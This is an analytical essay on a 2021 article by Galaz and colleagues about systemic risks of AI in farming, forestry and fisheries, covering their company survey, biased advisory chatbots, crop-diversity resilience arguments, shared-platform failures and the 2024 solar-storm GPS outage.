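# Galaz and colleagues on systemic risks from AI in farming, forestry and fisheries

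## What the 2021 article claims and what data it gathered

*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), by Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, is a journal article about what could go wrong as AI spreads through farming, forestry and fisheries. They argue that AI connects people, machines and ecosystems, so that trouble in one can spread to the others, and that AI ethics principles and regulation largely miss this kind of danger. The article also includes a survey of the companies that develop the technology, covering their locations and how much money they have raised.

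In most of this technology, sensors in the soil or on machines, drones or satellites collect measurements. A program trained on earlier measurements finds patterns in the new ones and turns them into a recommendation or a direct command to a machine, such as to water a field tonight or put less fertiliser on one strip. On farms this is part of precision agriculture, which means using sensors, positioning signals and software to vary treatment within and between fields. (Some precision agriculture, such as steering a tractor by satellite, needs no AI.) A conventional weed sprayer wets the whole field, while one with cameras and a trained model can treat only the weeds, which saves money and chemicals. Galaz and colleagues expect gains of this sort and ask what risks come with them.

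### Authors and versions

Victor Galaz, the lead author, was then deputy director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre at Stockholm University and also worked at the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics, part of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Galaz led the work with Princeton University's Global Systemic Risk group, which includes the second author, Miguel Centeno. Two of the fifteen authors, Daniel Jimenez and Brian King, came from CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres. Another, Seth Baum, is executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. The article's account of how shocks spread comes partly from Centeno's earlier work, and some of its examples of small farms with little data come from Jimenez's.

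Galaz, Centeno and colleagues released an earlier version of the article as a Beijer Institute discussion paper, *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021). It includes a long methods supplement and uses "machine intelligence" where the article uses "artificial intelligence". Galaz and colleagues published the peer-reviewed article in *Technology in Society* on 17 September 2021, in a volume dated November. Baum then wrote a short public summary, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*, which gives the investment totals.

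In February 2022, Asaf Tzachor and four colleagues made a related argument in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but only about agriculture. King is the only author who worked on both that paper and the 2021 article.

### What the authors mean by their terms

In the discussion paper, Galaz and colleagues use "risk" in its usual technical sense, the probability and severity of adverse effects. A systemic risk arises from interactions among people, machines and the environment, and its disruptions spread from one part of a system to others, a process they call "contagion". They use "sustainability" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to refer to the dependence of human development and prosperity on the biosphere and a stable Earth system. A production ecosystem is land or sea that people manage to yield goods such as crops, timber or fish.

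Galaz and colleagues use "AI" to mean any technology that uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, or deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. They acknowledge the technical difference between the two but set it aside because they are interested in social and ecological effects. Their argument doesn't depend on a particular kind of model. This has helped it stay relevant, since the chatbots that arrived a year or two later fit the same definition.

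The discussion paper covers the management of production ecosystems, the technical infrastructure behind them, and the information technology people use to make sense of a changing planet and act on it together. It leaves out AI's own energy use and carbon emissions, and how AI might help fight climate change, both of which other researchers had already covered. A reader therefore cannot learn from the paper whether AI does farming more good than harm.

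### The list of risks

The published abstract lists four risks:

- algorithmic bias and allocative harms
- unequal access and benefits
- cascading failures and external disruptions
- trade-offs between efficiency and resilience

The discussion paper explains each of these risks. Bias can enter when a model learns from data that represent some farms or regions better than others. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from some groups. Access is unequal largely because a large farm can spread the fixed cost of equipment over more acres than a small one can. A cascading failure starts in one part of a network and causes failures in others. External disruptions include cyberattacks. The last risk concerns resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep working. Managing a landscape for the highest output of one crop may leave it poorly able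 to withstand a drought or a new pest.

The listed risks do not all fit the article's definition of systemic risk equally well. A smallholder who cannot afford the software is at a real disadvantage, but the disruption does not spread. The same is true of a single farmer who gets bad advice from a biased model, at least until thousands of others follow the same model or the failed harvest affects buyers further along the supply chain. Only cascading failure matches the definition exactly. It seems fairest to read the list as risks that AI brings to production ecosystems, some of them strictly systemic and others systemic only at scale.

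The four risks come from a review of existing literature, and the company data do not test any of them. Galaz and colleagues reason partly by analogy with policing and health care, where other researchers had already documented biased algorithms. In their conclusion, they call many of the risks tentative and difficult to quantify with precision.

The discussion paper included a fifth risk, misinformation, which is missing from the published abstract. This risk concerned public debate about climate and the environment more than farming or forestry itself. Automated social media accounts, messages aimed at narrow groups, manipulated search results and emotionally charged content could in principle amplify existing confusion, and the resulting polarisation and mistrust of science could undermine climate action and crisis response. The authors had little evidence for this. They cited reports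 of automated accounts attacking the activist Greta Thunberg, and of conspiracy theories during the Australian bushfires of 2019, but urged caution because neither of the underlying studies had been peer reviewed. They wrote that the extent to which AI had worsened such campaigns was "poorly understood".

### The company survey

Galaz and colleagues gathered two new sets of data. They counted keywords in 186 documents on AI ethics, and they surveyed companies to find out where in the world and in which sectors AI is spreading.

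The authors had to build their own list of companies. Between July 2018 and February 2020, according to the discussion paper's supplement, they ran about 2,000 searches on Google, Google Scholar and Bing with combinations of 56 keywords, among them "precision forestry", "agtech" and "venture capital". They then checked industry reports, including some from Goldman Sachs and the agricultural investment firm AgFunder, for names the searches had missed. This gave them 424 organisations. They dropped 37 that they could not reach by email and another 48 that did not fit, such as universities and research institutes, which left 339 companies. They took funding data from Crunchbase, a commercial database of company fundraising, which had figures for 177 of the 339.

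| Sector | Companies | With funding data |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 275 | 145 |
| Forestry | 11 | 9 |
| Aquaculture and marine harvesting | 53 | 23 |
| Total | 339 | 177 |

So this is mostly a survey of farm technology. Eleven companies is very little to go on for the world's forests.

Baum's summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute puts total investment at $8.5 billion over 2007-2020, most of it in agriculture. The United States had by far the largest number of companies, yet Chinese investment was almost 3.5 times the American. Those figures put a ceiling on the American sum. If China's total was about 3.5 times that of the United States, the two together make 4.5 American shares, and since they cannot exceed $8.5 billion, the American share was at most about $1.9 billion. (The funding data in the discussion paper stop in 2019, a year earlier than Baum's, so the counts of companies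 and the dollar total may not describe exactly the same set.)

These numbers are uncertain. Galaz and colleagues searched in English, recognised that this could skew the sample, and used the industry reports to correct for it. But many of those reports came from Western banks and investors, so the American lead in company numbers may partly reflect where they looked. The funding total could be too low, because it omits whatever the 162 companies without Crunchbase data had raised, or too high, because it includes everything the other 177 raised, whether or not they spent it on AI.

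A few very large deals can also swing a national total. In 2025, three deals made up about half of all the venture capital that British AI firms received, according to *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A few big Chinese fundraisings could have had the same effect in the farming data.

It is also unclear how many of the 339 companies used AI. The supplement describes a screen for companies that explicitly applied big data analytics and machine intelligence. But the 37 organisations that could not be reached and the 48 that did not fit account for the entire drop from 424 to 339, so the screen either came before the count of 424 or removed no companies. The list has 50 farming companies under "IoT", meaning internet-connected devices, along with 13 that make sensors and 4 in biotechnology.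 Some of these surely used machine learning, but others may have had only a slight connection to it.

### The 14% figure

Galaz and colleagues also wanted to know how these companies handled data and whether they worried about bias. They sent all 339 companies 11 questions about how they applied machine intelligence and about privacy, cybersecurity and transparency. They extended the deadline from March to the end of May 2020 because of the pandemic. Only 23 companies completed the questionnaire, so the researchers searched the companies' websites for public data principles, policies or practices. They found some at 46 companies, or 14%. Another 285 had a website without any, and 8 had no working website.

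The 14% is, if anything, generous, because 44 of those 46 companies had only a privacy policy covering users' personal data. Just two of the 339 companies had anything more specific. One had signed up to a set of data principles, and the other published its data practices. But a missing web page is weak evidence of bad conduct, since a firm may cover data use in its contracts with farmers. Whether a company has a privacy policy also has no bearing on whether its model gives good advice on a small farm.

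### From companies to farms

Data on companies and funding can show where firms are and where investors have put money, but not how many farms use the products, on how much land, or with what results. A start-up in California, for example, may sell to growers in Brazil or have almost no customers. Galaz and colleagues nevertheless list a "global uptake" of AI in farming, forestry and marine management among the highlights of the published article. A single total for fourteen years also cannot establish that investment was "increasing rapidly", as the abstract cautiously suggests. The discussion paper relies on outside estimates for evidence of growth, such as a record $1.5 billion of investment in agricultural technology in 2017.

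More recent investment figures are modest, at least in Europe. According to the OECD's *AI in agriculture*, a chapter of *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), venture capital for farm-AI start-ups in the European Union came to $57 million in 2024, down from a peak of $62 million the year before. That was around half a percent of all venture capital going to AI start-ups in the EU. These figures leave out government spending and what established companies spend internally. The French firm Augmenta, which makes equipment that adjusts nitrogen doses as a machine crosses the field, stopped being a start-up in 2023, when the machinery maker CNH Industrial bought it. The discussion paper by Galaz and colleagues had already mentioned this "much less visible" route, by which deep learning enters equipment that people already use.

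Figures on AI use depend heavily on what a survey asks. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 4.5% of businesses in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months, the lowest share of any sector. The share for all businesses was 19.2%. The survey covers only businesses with employees, so it excludes family farms without hired staff.

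In the United States, Bick, Blandin and Deming instead asked individual workers whether they use generative AI for their job, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. About 35% of those in the same group of industries said yes in the second quarter of 2026, slightly fewer than in 2024. The difference in country can hardly explain such a wide gap. A farm manager who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user in the American survey, but the manager's employer could truthfully answer no in the Canadian one.

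The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has asked farms about precision agriculture since 2021. USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reports that 22% of farms used it in 2025, down from 27% in 2023, with state figures ranging from 4% in West Virginia to 50% in North Dakota. The definition includes satellite guidance, electronic ear tags and robotic milking, so the 22% does not measure AI use, though it does suggest that farms have not been rushing to digitise.

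The Canadian figure is the closest to the 2021 article's subject, the use of AI in production itself, and it is low. But a count of businesses gives a market garden the same weight as a 5,000-hectare grain farm. For risks that spread, the share of land or output that depends on the same few systems would be more useful, and none of these surveys measures it. The OECD found so little data on adoption of any kind in the EU that it used start-up activity as a guide instead, much as Galaz and colleagues had done five years earlier.

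## Biased data, unequal access and the cost of optimising for yield

Farms have been slow to take up AI, but those that do use it can get wrong advice. In the discussion paper, Galaz and colleagues name three biases that can cause this.

Training data bias arises when a model learns from poor, limited or unrepresentative data. Unless people with local knowledge check its output first, a model developed where data are scarce may give small-scale farmers the wrong management advice, making it harder for them to keep their yields high and stable. The gaps in the data are systematic. According to Tzachor and colleagues, agricultural research has for decades favoured wheat, rice and maize over crops that matter more to the poorest producers, such as cassava and sorghum. Typical datasets also underrepresent mixed systems, such as grazing animals among trees.

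Transfer context bias is error that arises when a model built for one setting is used in another. A model may work on the big, well-measured farm where it was developed but fail on a small one. In their discussion paper, Galaz and colleagues give a real example from forestry, where models for monitoring forests and the carbon they store caused controversy after being moved from Australia to Indonesia. They tentatively attribute only part of the controversy to the transfer. They add that a model can also go wrong in its original setting, because the climate and ecosystems change while its training data stay the same.

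Interpretation bias occurs when the model works as intended but the user draws the wrong conclusion from its output. Galaz and colleagues cite farmers who use precision equipment to put more nitrogen on the low-yielding parts of rain-fed fields, hoping to raise the yield there. This increases fertiliser use, which the equipment could have reduced. The yield map may be accurate, but if that ground yields little because it is dry or shallow, the crop can't use the extra nitrogen, and much of it ends up in streams or the air.

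### Testing the advice

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the first two biases. The team, who work for Digital Green, a non-profit that runs the advice chatbot FarmerChat, tested ten language models on 1,197 farming questions from the Indian state of Bihar. They compared each answer with a list of facts that agronomists had approved. Without special training, the models gave between 13% and 42% of those facts. Further training on expert answers raised one small model, GPT-4o Mini, from 26% to 50%.

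Even after that training, the model did better on maize than on vegetables, scoring 58.5% against 47.1% on a measure that combines completeness and correctness. Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to thinner training data on vegetables, a fairly clear case of training data bias. The comparison uses only 211 questions across 19 combinations of crop and topic, or about 11 each, so the exact gap is uncertain. They also found that basic advice on plant nutrition carries over between countries but advice on rice pests does not, because Bihar and western Kenya have different pests and pesticide rules.

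The models in this test, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The models lost most of their points for leaving out facts, so a low score doesn't mean an answer was dangerous. On 200 pesticide questions, the untrained models contradicted the experts about 3% of the time.

Other tests have given much better results. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) gives an accuracy of 97.53% for Krishi Sathi, another Indian chatbot, as measured by its developers. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, asked agronomists to grade several models' answers, and the agronomists rated all of them highly. These results can all be true, because an agronomist may be satisfied with a sound answer that leaves out half of what a colleague would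 have added. The stricter test seems more useful for a farmer who needs the dose as well as the name of the chemical.

### When a local error becomes systemic

Manorama News's *AI Farming Advice Gone Awry* (2026) describes a farmer in China who lost about 25 acres of sesame after following a chatbot's advice. A loss like this is local, but if farms share a model, its bad advice can make them all fail at once.

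In an invented example, 10,000 farms of equal size each have a 10% chance every year of getting advice that makes them lose half their crop. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 farms suffer each year and the region always loses close to 5% of its harvest. If all the farms follow one model that is either right for everyone or wrong for everyone, the region loses nothing in nine years out of ten and half its harvest in the tenth. The average loss is 5% in both cases, but grain stores, insurers and buyers can plan for a steady 5% loss. Losing half the harvest at once would push up prices and hurt people who never used the model.

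FarmerChat, a chatbot that advises farmers, has answered more than 1.5 million questions in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Singh and colleagues found that about 20% of question types make up 70% of the questions asked, so a mistake in one popular answer could reach many farms in the same season. But farmers in the four countries grow different crops under different weather, and many ignore the chatbot's advice.

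An error can also spread without a shared model. The farmer who puts too much nitrogen on poor ground pollutes water that people use downstream. A government that relies on a forest carbon model built for another country could get its policy wrong for every forest it manages.

### Who gains

The argument about access starts with cost, which small farms must spread over less land. A $50,000 set of cameras for a sprayer (an invented price) would cost $50 a hectare on a 1,000-hectare farm and $25,000 a hectare on a 2-hectare one. Large farms also have more wages to save through automation. Tzachor and colleagues point out that small-scale farmers run about 475 million of the world's roughly 570 million farms, or 83%, and that poor internet coverage may shut many of them out altogether. Singh and colleagues estimate that smallholders produce about a third of the world's food. Exclusion would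 therefore affect most farms but a minority of output, making it a bigger problem for fairness than for the global food supply.

Farmers who do get access may become dependent on the companies that provide it. Galaz and colleagues note that many suppliers of seed, chemicals and machinery now present themselves as data companies. Critics fear that these firms could use what they know about a farm to charge the farmer more or tie them into a bad contract. Tzachor and colleagues worry that smallholders will get locked into proprietary systems that they don't fully understand. A farmer whose soil and yield records are stored in one company's format may have to give them up to switch to another company.

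Since 2021, chatbots have weakened the argument that cost limits access to AI, because an extra user costs the provider little and needs only a phone. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes farmers using basic smartphones to get advice in local languages about pests, weather, prices and government support. The World Bank supports such projects and the article is promotional, but the basic point about price is hard to dispute.

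Collis and colleagues report more mixed results from an initiative they worked on, which was funded by the Gates Foundation and built five AI advice services for Kenya and Bihar. A survey of more than 800 users found them more satisfied than users of other digital farm services in the same places. But 33% said the advice was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. The true figure for smallholders is probably higher, since 30% of those surveyed had a university degree or similar qualification. The software also misrecognised speech. In one case it got the Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" wrong and searched for advice about mosquitoes, even though Hindi is one of the better-covered languages.

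Half of the farmers who hadn't acted on the advice said they couldn't get or afford the necessary supplies. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, describes a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize and learns from an app that it has fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates crops across Africa. The subtitle is "Knowing the problem doesn't pay for the solution." Cheap advice may therefore be most useful to farmers who already have some money, a milder version of the inequality that the 2021 article predicted.

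It is still unclear how much AI advice raises harvests. An opinion piece in Devex, *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, counts more than 15 randomised trials of digital advice in eight countries and cites a pooled analysis in which yields improved overall. Those trials include text messages, videos and recorded calls, and some early services had little effect. For chatbots, the registration of a trial in 600 Kenyan villages, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, says rigorous evidence is still limited. The trial will compare knowledge, farming practices, yields and income in villages with and without FarmerChat. Another trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages and runs until December 2027. A third, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*,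 randomly assigns 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria to four groups and measures farmers' investment in fertiliser and their harvests.

### Remedies for the data problems

Among other remedies, Tzachor and colleagues propose that research institutes and farms follow shared data standards, so that others can find, open and combine their records. Institutes now collect a great deal of data that nobody else can use because it isn't in a common format.

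Data cooperatives are platforms that their members own and control. The Ag Data Coalition in the United States stores farmers' data and lets them decide which agencies or researchers may see it. The Grower Information Services Cooperative pools members' data and gives them analysis in return. Cooperatives face a trade-off, since farmers deserve payment for data that others profit from, but high prices would stop useful non-commercial work. Tzachor and colleagues suggest separate licences for commercial and non-commercial users, or sharing only within a group whose members all stand to gain.

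Galaz and colleagues want ecologists, rural anthropologists and ethicists to join the teams that design the software, and smallholders to be paid for taking part. An anthropologist might notice that a model leaves out who does the weeding, some of which is done by children on many farms. An ecologist might ask how a higher yield affects the soil.

The measures address different biases. Standards and cooperatives help with bias in training data, but only where somebody has collected the data. A cooperative of American grain growers, for example, will mostly improve models for American grain. Wider design teams would include people who know the place where farmers will use the tool, which would help when a model is transferred somewhere it doesn't suit or a map is misread.

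Collis and colleagues have since tried out part of this programme. The initiative in Kenya and Bihar built its data platform on FarmStack, a data-sharing system from Digital Green that Tzachor and colleagues had mentioned as a promising example. The teams had trouble sharing data because they lacked standards and the staff time to prepare datasets, and because some partners feared for their competitive position. A common platform can reduce the effort of sharing, but Collis and colleagues found the lack of incentives harder to fix. Competing companies would presumably find sharing data even harder, since these teams had a common funder and had committed to cooperate.

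### The argument about efficiency and resilience

Even if the data were good and every farmer had access, Galaz and colleagues would still see a danger in using AI to make land more productive. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. AI tools optimise a small number of outputs, such as the yield of one crop.
2. Managing land for a small number of outputs reduces the diversity of crops and wild species on it.
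3. Land with less diversity is less resilient.
4. Wide use of these tools therefore makes regime shifts more likely.

A regime shift is a large, lasting and sometimes irreversible change in how an ecosystem works. In some dry rangelands, for example, woody shrubs have replaced the grass that cattle eat.

The ecologists Holling and Meffe made the middle part of this argument long before the current interest in AI, in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (1996). They argued that managers who suppress natural variation make a system less able to withstand disturbance. For example, putting out every small fire lets dead wood build up until a fire comes that nobody can stop. They also argued that early success makes the problem worse, because an agency that has controlled its forest or river well stops monitoring it and concentrates on doing the same thing more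 cheaply, while the public comes to depend on the results. Their "Golden Rule" was to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

Cox (2016) tried to set out the steps of this theory in *The pathology of command and control*, complaining that scholars had stated it loosely. In Cox's version, a central authority simplifies a complex system, picks one or a few outputs to maximise and suppresses whatever doesn't serve them. The authority need not be a government, so it could in principle be a software company. Cox adds that an authority can also fail by applying one solution everywhere, including in places it fits badly, much as in transfer context bias. But Cox does not condemn all central control, some of which is unavoidable or even desirable.

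The claim that AI optimises a few outputs is true of only some tools. A camera-guided sprayer reduces herbicide use, and a chatbot answers whatever the farmer asks. Farmers may not want the highest yield either, judging by the title of *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026), an International Food Policy Research Institute article on what farmers value in digital advice.

Galaz and colleagues reason that automation pays best on large farms and so "could" encourage larger and simpler landscapes. They cite other researchers for this and do not measure changes in field size or wildlife. Gong (2026), in *Managing farm size as a nature-based solution to restore global crop diversity*, looked at 211 countries from 1961 to 2020 and found that crop diversity had generally risen, though it fell in a third of them. Evenness, which is high when no crop dominates, fell in nearly half. Six decades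 of mechanisation and chemicals therefore did not reduce crop diversity everywhere. However, diversity can fall locally even when the national figure rises, because a country can add crops overall while each of its regions specialises in one.

The link from diversity to resilience has the best evidence. University of Minnesota researchers studied the harvests of 176 crops in 91 countries from 1961 to 2010 and found that countries with more diverse crops had steadier harvests. Some of the least diverse countries could expect to lose a quarter or more of their harvest about every 8 years, and some of the most diverse only about once in 100 years. The 100-year figure must be a statistical estimate, because the data cover 50 years. Irrigation also steadied harvests.

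Meng, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to 131 countries and the years up to 2020 in *Larger nations benefit more than smaller nations from the stabilizing effects of crop diversity*. They confirmed the effect but found it weaker in small countries, and doubted that diversification would work everywhere. They also found that having more farms makes a country's harvest steadier. If AI helps large farms buy out small ones, a country could lose some stability even if it grew the same crops.

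The last step, from variable harvests to regime shifts, is the weakest. These studies measure how much harvests vary, and a harvest that falls in a drought and recovers the next year is not a regime shift. Evidence for a regime shift would have to show that simpler farming brings an ecosystem closer to a threshold beyond which it can't easily recover. That may well be true of particular soils, rangelands or fisheries, but the crop statistics cannot establish it, and none of this work isolates the effect of AI.

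### An invented example

In a made-up example, a single crop yields 10 tonnes per hectare in a normal year and 2 in a drought, while a mixture of crops yields 8.5 and 7. If the probability of drought is *p*, the single crop averages 10 − 8*p* tonnes and the mixture averages 8.5 − 1.5*p*. The two averages are equal when 6.5*p* = 1.5, so *p* is about 23%.

| Chance of drought in a year | Single crop, average (t/ha) | Mixture, average (t/ha) |
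|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.20 | 8.35 |
| 23% | 8.15 | 8.15 |
| 25% | 8.00 | 8.13 |

A model trained on data from decades with a 10% drought rate will recommend the single crop, which is correct by its own criterion. If the climate changes and the rate rises to 25%, the recommendation becomes wrong, and new data will not correct it quickly. The chance of two droughts or fewer in a decade is 53% at the new rate, while the chance of two or more is 26% at the old rate. Ten years of harvests could therefore easily be too little data for either the model or the farmer to tell whether the rate had changed.

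The mistake reduces the average yield by only about an eighth of a tonne per hectare. But in bad years the single crop loses 80% of its normal yield, compared with 18% for the mixture. A family that relies on each year's harvest to eat or repay a loan might sensibly choose the mixture even at the old drought rate. If a whole region has followed the same recommendation, every farm has its bad year at the same time.

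We don't yet know whether real mixtures behave like this one. Sawadogo and Ben-Ari (2026) say in *An open-access dataset of global experimental yields* that the performance of organic and diversified farming is still intensely debated. They have collected yearly yields from 73 experimental sites, with 322 comparisons against conventional farming, which should let researchers check whether diversity lowers yields in good years and raises them in bad ones.

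### The choice of objective

The example also suggests the best reply to the efficiency argument, which is that the harm depends on the objective people choose rather than on optimisation itself. The software would have picked the mixture if someone had set it to maximise yield in a drought year. Tzachor and colleagues accept something like this when they call for codes of conduct that put ecological integrity ahead of yield.

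AI might even make diverse farming cheaper. A big machine needs a wide, uniform field to cover its price and its driver's wages. Small driverless robots could tend narrow strips of different crops at less extra cost. Mixed farming also takes a lot of knowledge about which crops to combine and which pests to expect, and good advice on a phone could supply some of it.

This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that what the AI recommends depends on who sets its objective. Buyers mostly pay by the tonne. A farmer with drought insurance keeps the extra tonne and a half in good years and passes much of the loss in bad years to the insurer, so a model that maximises that farmer's income would still recommend the single crop.

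## How failures and attacks could spread through food production

A badly chosen objective can do harm even when all the equipment works. Galaz and colleagues also discuss what happens when something breaks or someone sabotages it.

An automated farm depends on a chain of equipment, much of it far away. Few farms have the computing power to analyse their own sensor data, so they usually send the data over a wireless network to a remote data centre, which returns the results the same way, often within moments. A failure anywhere in the chain can stop the farm's machines or, worse, leave them running on false information.

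A fault can affect other farms and businesses in two ways. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. If the automatic feeders on a fish farm stop, the fish reach harvest size late and the processing plant has nothing to process. In a common-cause failure, something many farms depend on fails and disrupts them all at once, without any farm affecting another. Storage helps against a cascade, because a plant with a week's supply can keep running through a week's interruption. Having farms depend on different things helps more against a common-cause failure.

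Galaz and colleagues mostly describe cascades, in which problems in a regional network of connected farms spread to the region's food supply. They give no real example of this. Their discussion of how cyberattacks spread relies on the case of a former Monsanto employee who was allegedly caught at an airport with stolen copies of the company's "Nutrient Optimizer" software. The theft might have cost Monsanto money, but it didn't disrupt any farms.

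### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for an accident that arises from a system's complexity and tight links, even when its parts are well managed. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The system must be complex, so that its parts affect one another in ways the operators did not plan and cannot easily see. It must also be tightly coupled, so that one step follows another with too little slack for anyone to intervene. A nuclear plant meets both conditions, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture next week.

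Galaz and colleagues borrow the term without checking whether farming meets the two conditions. It probably meets the first, because soil, weather, pests and prices already interact in ways nobody fully understands, and software adds connections the farmer can't see. For instance, a company may retrain its model on harvests that the model's earlier advice helped produce.

The links in food production are fairly loose, at least for grain, because grain keeps for months and a region with a poor harvest can buy from another if it has the money. Crops also grow slowly enough that a farmer may notice yellowing leaves and overrule the software. But slow growth can also hide a mistake until harvest, and many farmers then have to wait until the next year to correct it.

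Other kinds of food production have much less slack. Hens in a closed barn can die within hours if the fans stop on a hot day, and fish in a crowded tank need a constant supply of oxygen. Perrow's theory therefore fits a highly automated chicken barn better than a wheat field, though it fits the field more closely during the few weeks when the farmer has to plant.

### Shared platforms

Tzachor and colleagues expect commercial farms to rely on a few machine-learning platforms, so large areas of land would depend on what they call "centralized points of failure". They imagine one set of algorithms watering, fertilising and inspecting a huge area of genetically identical plants. A faulty model or badly calibrated sensors could over-fertilise the whole area, damaging the soil's microbes and possibly causing crops to fail on a large scale.

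TensorFlow and PyTorch, which Galaz and colleagues give as examples of shared platforms, are a poor fit. Both are free libraries of ready-made code that programmers use to build and run models. A company that makes a weed sprayer installs a copy and trains its own model, so the sprayer would keep working if the library's website went down. An outage at a remote service that analyses data for thousands of farms, by contrast, would cut off all of them.

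A flaw in a library would still reach every company that installed the faulty version, and it could crash many products or give attackers a way into them. It would be less likely to make them all over-fertilise, because each company has its own training data and its own rules for turning a prediction into a dose. The over-fertilising example requires farms to share a trained model, or at least the same sensors. The market share of each farm-advice or machinery company would therefore be a better guide to that danger than the popularity of PyTorch.

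The earlier example of bad crop advice compared fully independent errors with one shared model, but there are cases in between. Suppose that 1,000 farms each face a 1% chance a year of a damaging software error:

| Source of errors | Average failures a year | More than 30 farms fail | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent on each farm | 10 | About once in 16 million years | Practically never |
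| Ten separate models, 100 farms each | 10 | About once in 10 years | Practically never |
| One shared model | 10 | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |

Splitting the farms among ten models makes bad years more frequent but much smaller, usually affecting 100 farms instead of 1,000. This assumes the models fail independently, which they may not if their developers used the same data. Even if only a tenth of each farm's risk came from a shared component, all 1,000 farms would fail together about once in 1,000 years.

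Sharing a model may still be worthwhile for some farms. A big supplier may test its product better than ten small ones could, and if that cut the yearly chance of error from 1% to 0.2%, the average number of failures would drop from 10 to 2 a year. Whether that is worth the risk of losing all 1,000 farms at once depends on whether the rest of the food system could cope.

Tzachor and colleagues also worry about speed, because automated systems can react to one another faster than people can respond. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated grain trading could crash that quickly, and so might electricity supplies if thousands of irrigation pumps switched on at the same drop in price. Crops can't fail that fast, so the more realistic problem on farms is a bad instruction that nobody notices for weeks.

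### The solar storm of May 2024

The best real example of many farms failing together came from a geomagnetic storm and did not involve AI. The Gannon storm, the strongest in 20 years, reached Earth on 10 May 2024 and disturbed the signals from GPS and similar satellites. It came during corn planting in the American Midwest, where rain had already put several states behind schedule.

Farmers use satellite positioning to steer tractors in straight, parallel lines. It also lets planting machines shut off individual rows where there is already seed, which a driver can't do by hand. Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* that automated steering is used on 72% of US planted land. During the storm, some farmers kept planting in crooked rows, while others stopped. A Minnesota farmer told MPR News, in *Gannon solar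 storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*, that her planting equipment had no switch for manual operation.

Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, and coauthors estimated the cost of the outage by calculating the loss on one typical farm in each of 12 states and multiplying it by an assumed number of affected farms. Each farm's loss is the area it could not plant during the outage times the yield lost from planting that much land later.

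For Illinois, they assumed a four-hour outage and a planter that covers 21.2 acres an hour, which leaves 84.8 acres unplanted. The planter is busy every day, so the same number of acres has to be planted at the end of the season instead. Corn planted in the week of the storm should give 98% of its potential yield, but corn planted three weeks later only 74%. On land that could yield 203 bushels an acre, the farm loses about 49 bushels an acre, or 4,132 bushels in all, worth about $16,500 at $4 a bushel.

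Griffin and colleagues did not know how many farms had vulnerable receivers, so they tried 25% and 75% of farms with satellite guidance. They also varied planter width and the length of the delay.

| Affected farms | Planter | Loss if planted 1 week late | Loss if planted 3 weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,580 (25%) | 12-row | $70 million | $424 million |
| 39,580 (25%) | 16-row | $94 million | $565 million |
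| 118,735 (75%) | 12-row | $212 million | $1.27 billion |
| 118,735 (75%) | 16-row | $282 million | $1.70 billion |

The delay matters most, since going from one week to three multiplies the loss by six.

Most published figures fit somewhere in this table. *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* gave an early estimate of $500 million, and *Could last year’s Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* (Klaudt, 2025), from Kansas State's news service, gave $565 million. In June 2026, MPR News reported more than $1 billion in total and an average of $17,000 per affected farm, both close to the high scenarios. The same month, the US National Science Foundation's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions* (2026) gave only "hundreds of millions of dollars". These figures do not independently confirm one another, and the 2026 figures came without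 a new method.

The highest estimate looks too high. If 118,735 farms each lose 84.8 acres of planting in four hours, the total is about 10 million acres. Based on the planting progress that Griffin and colleagues report, farmers in the 12 states planted only about that many acres of corn in the whole week. The estimate is probably too high because it counts farms with satellite guidance whether or not they grow corn, and assumes that every affected farm was planting when the signal failed. A three-week delay also seems long for most farms, since planting had caught up with its usual pace by 26 May.

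MPR News describes GPS as largely out for a couple of days in the Dakotas and northern Minnesota, and the estimates cover only corn, so the total could be higher. Even so, a figure in the low hundreds of millions is easier to defend than a billion.

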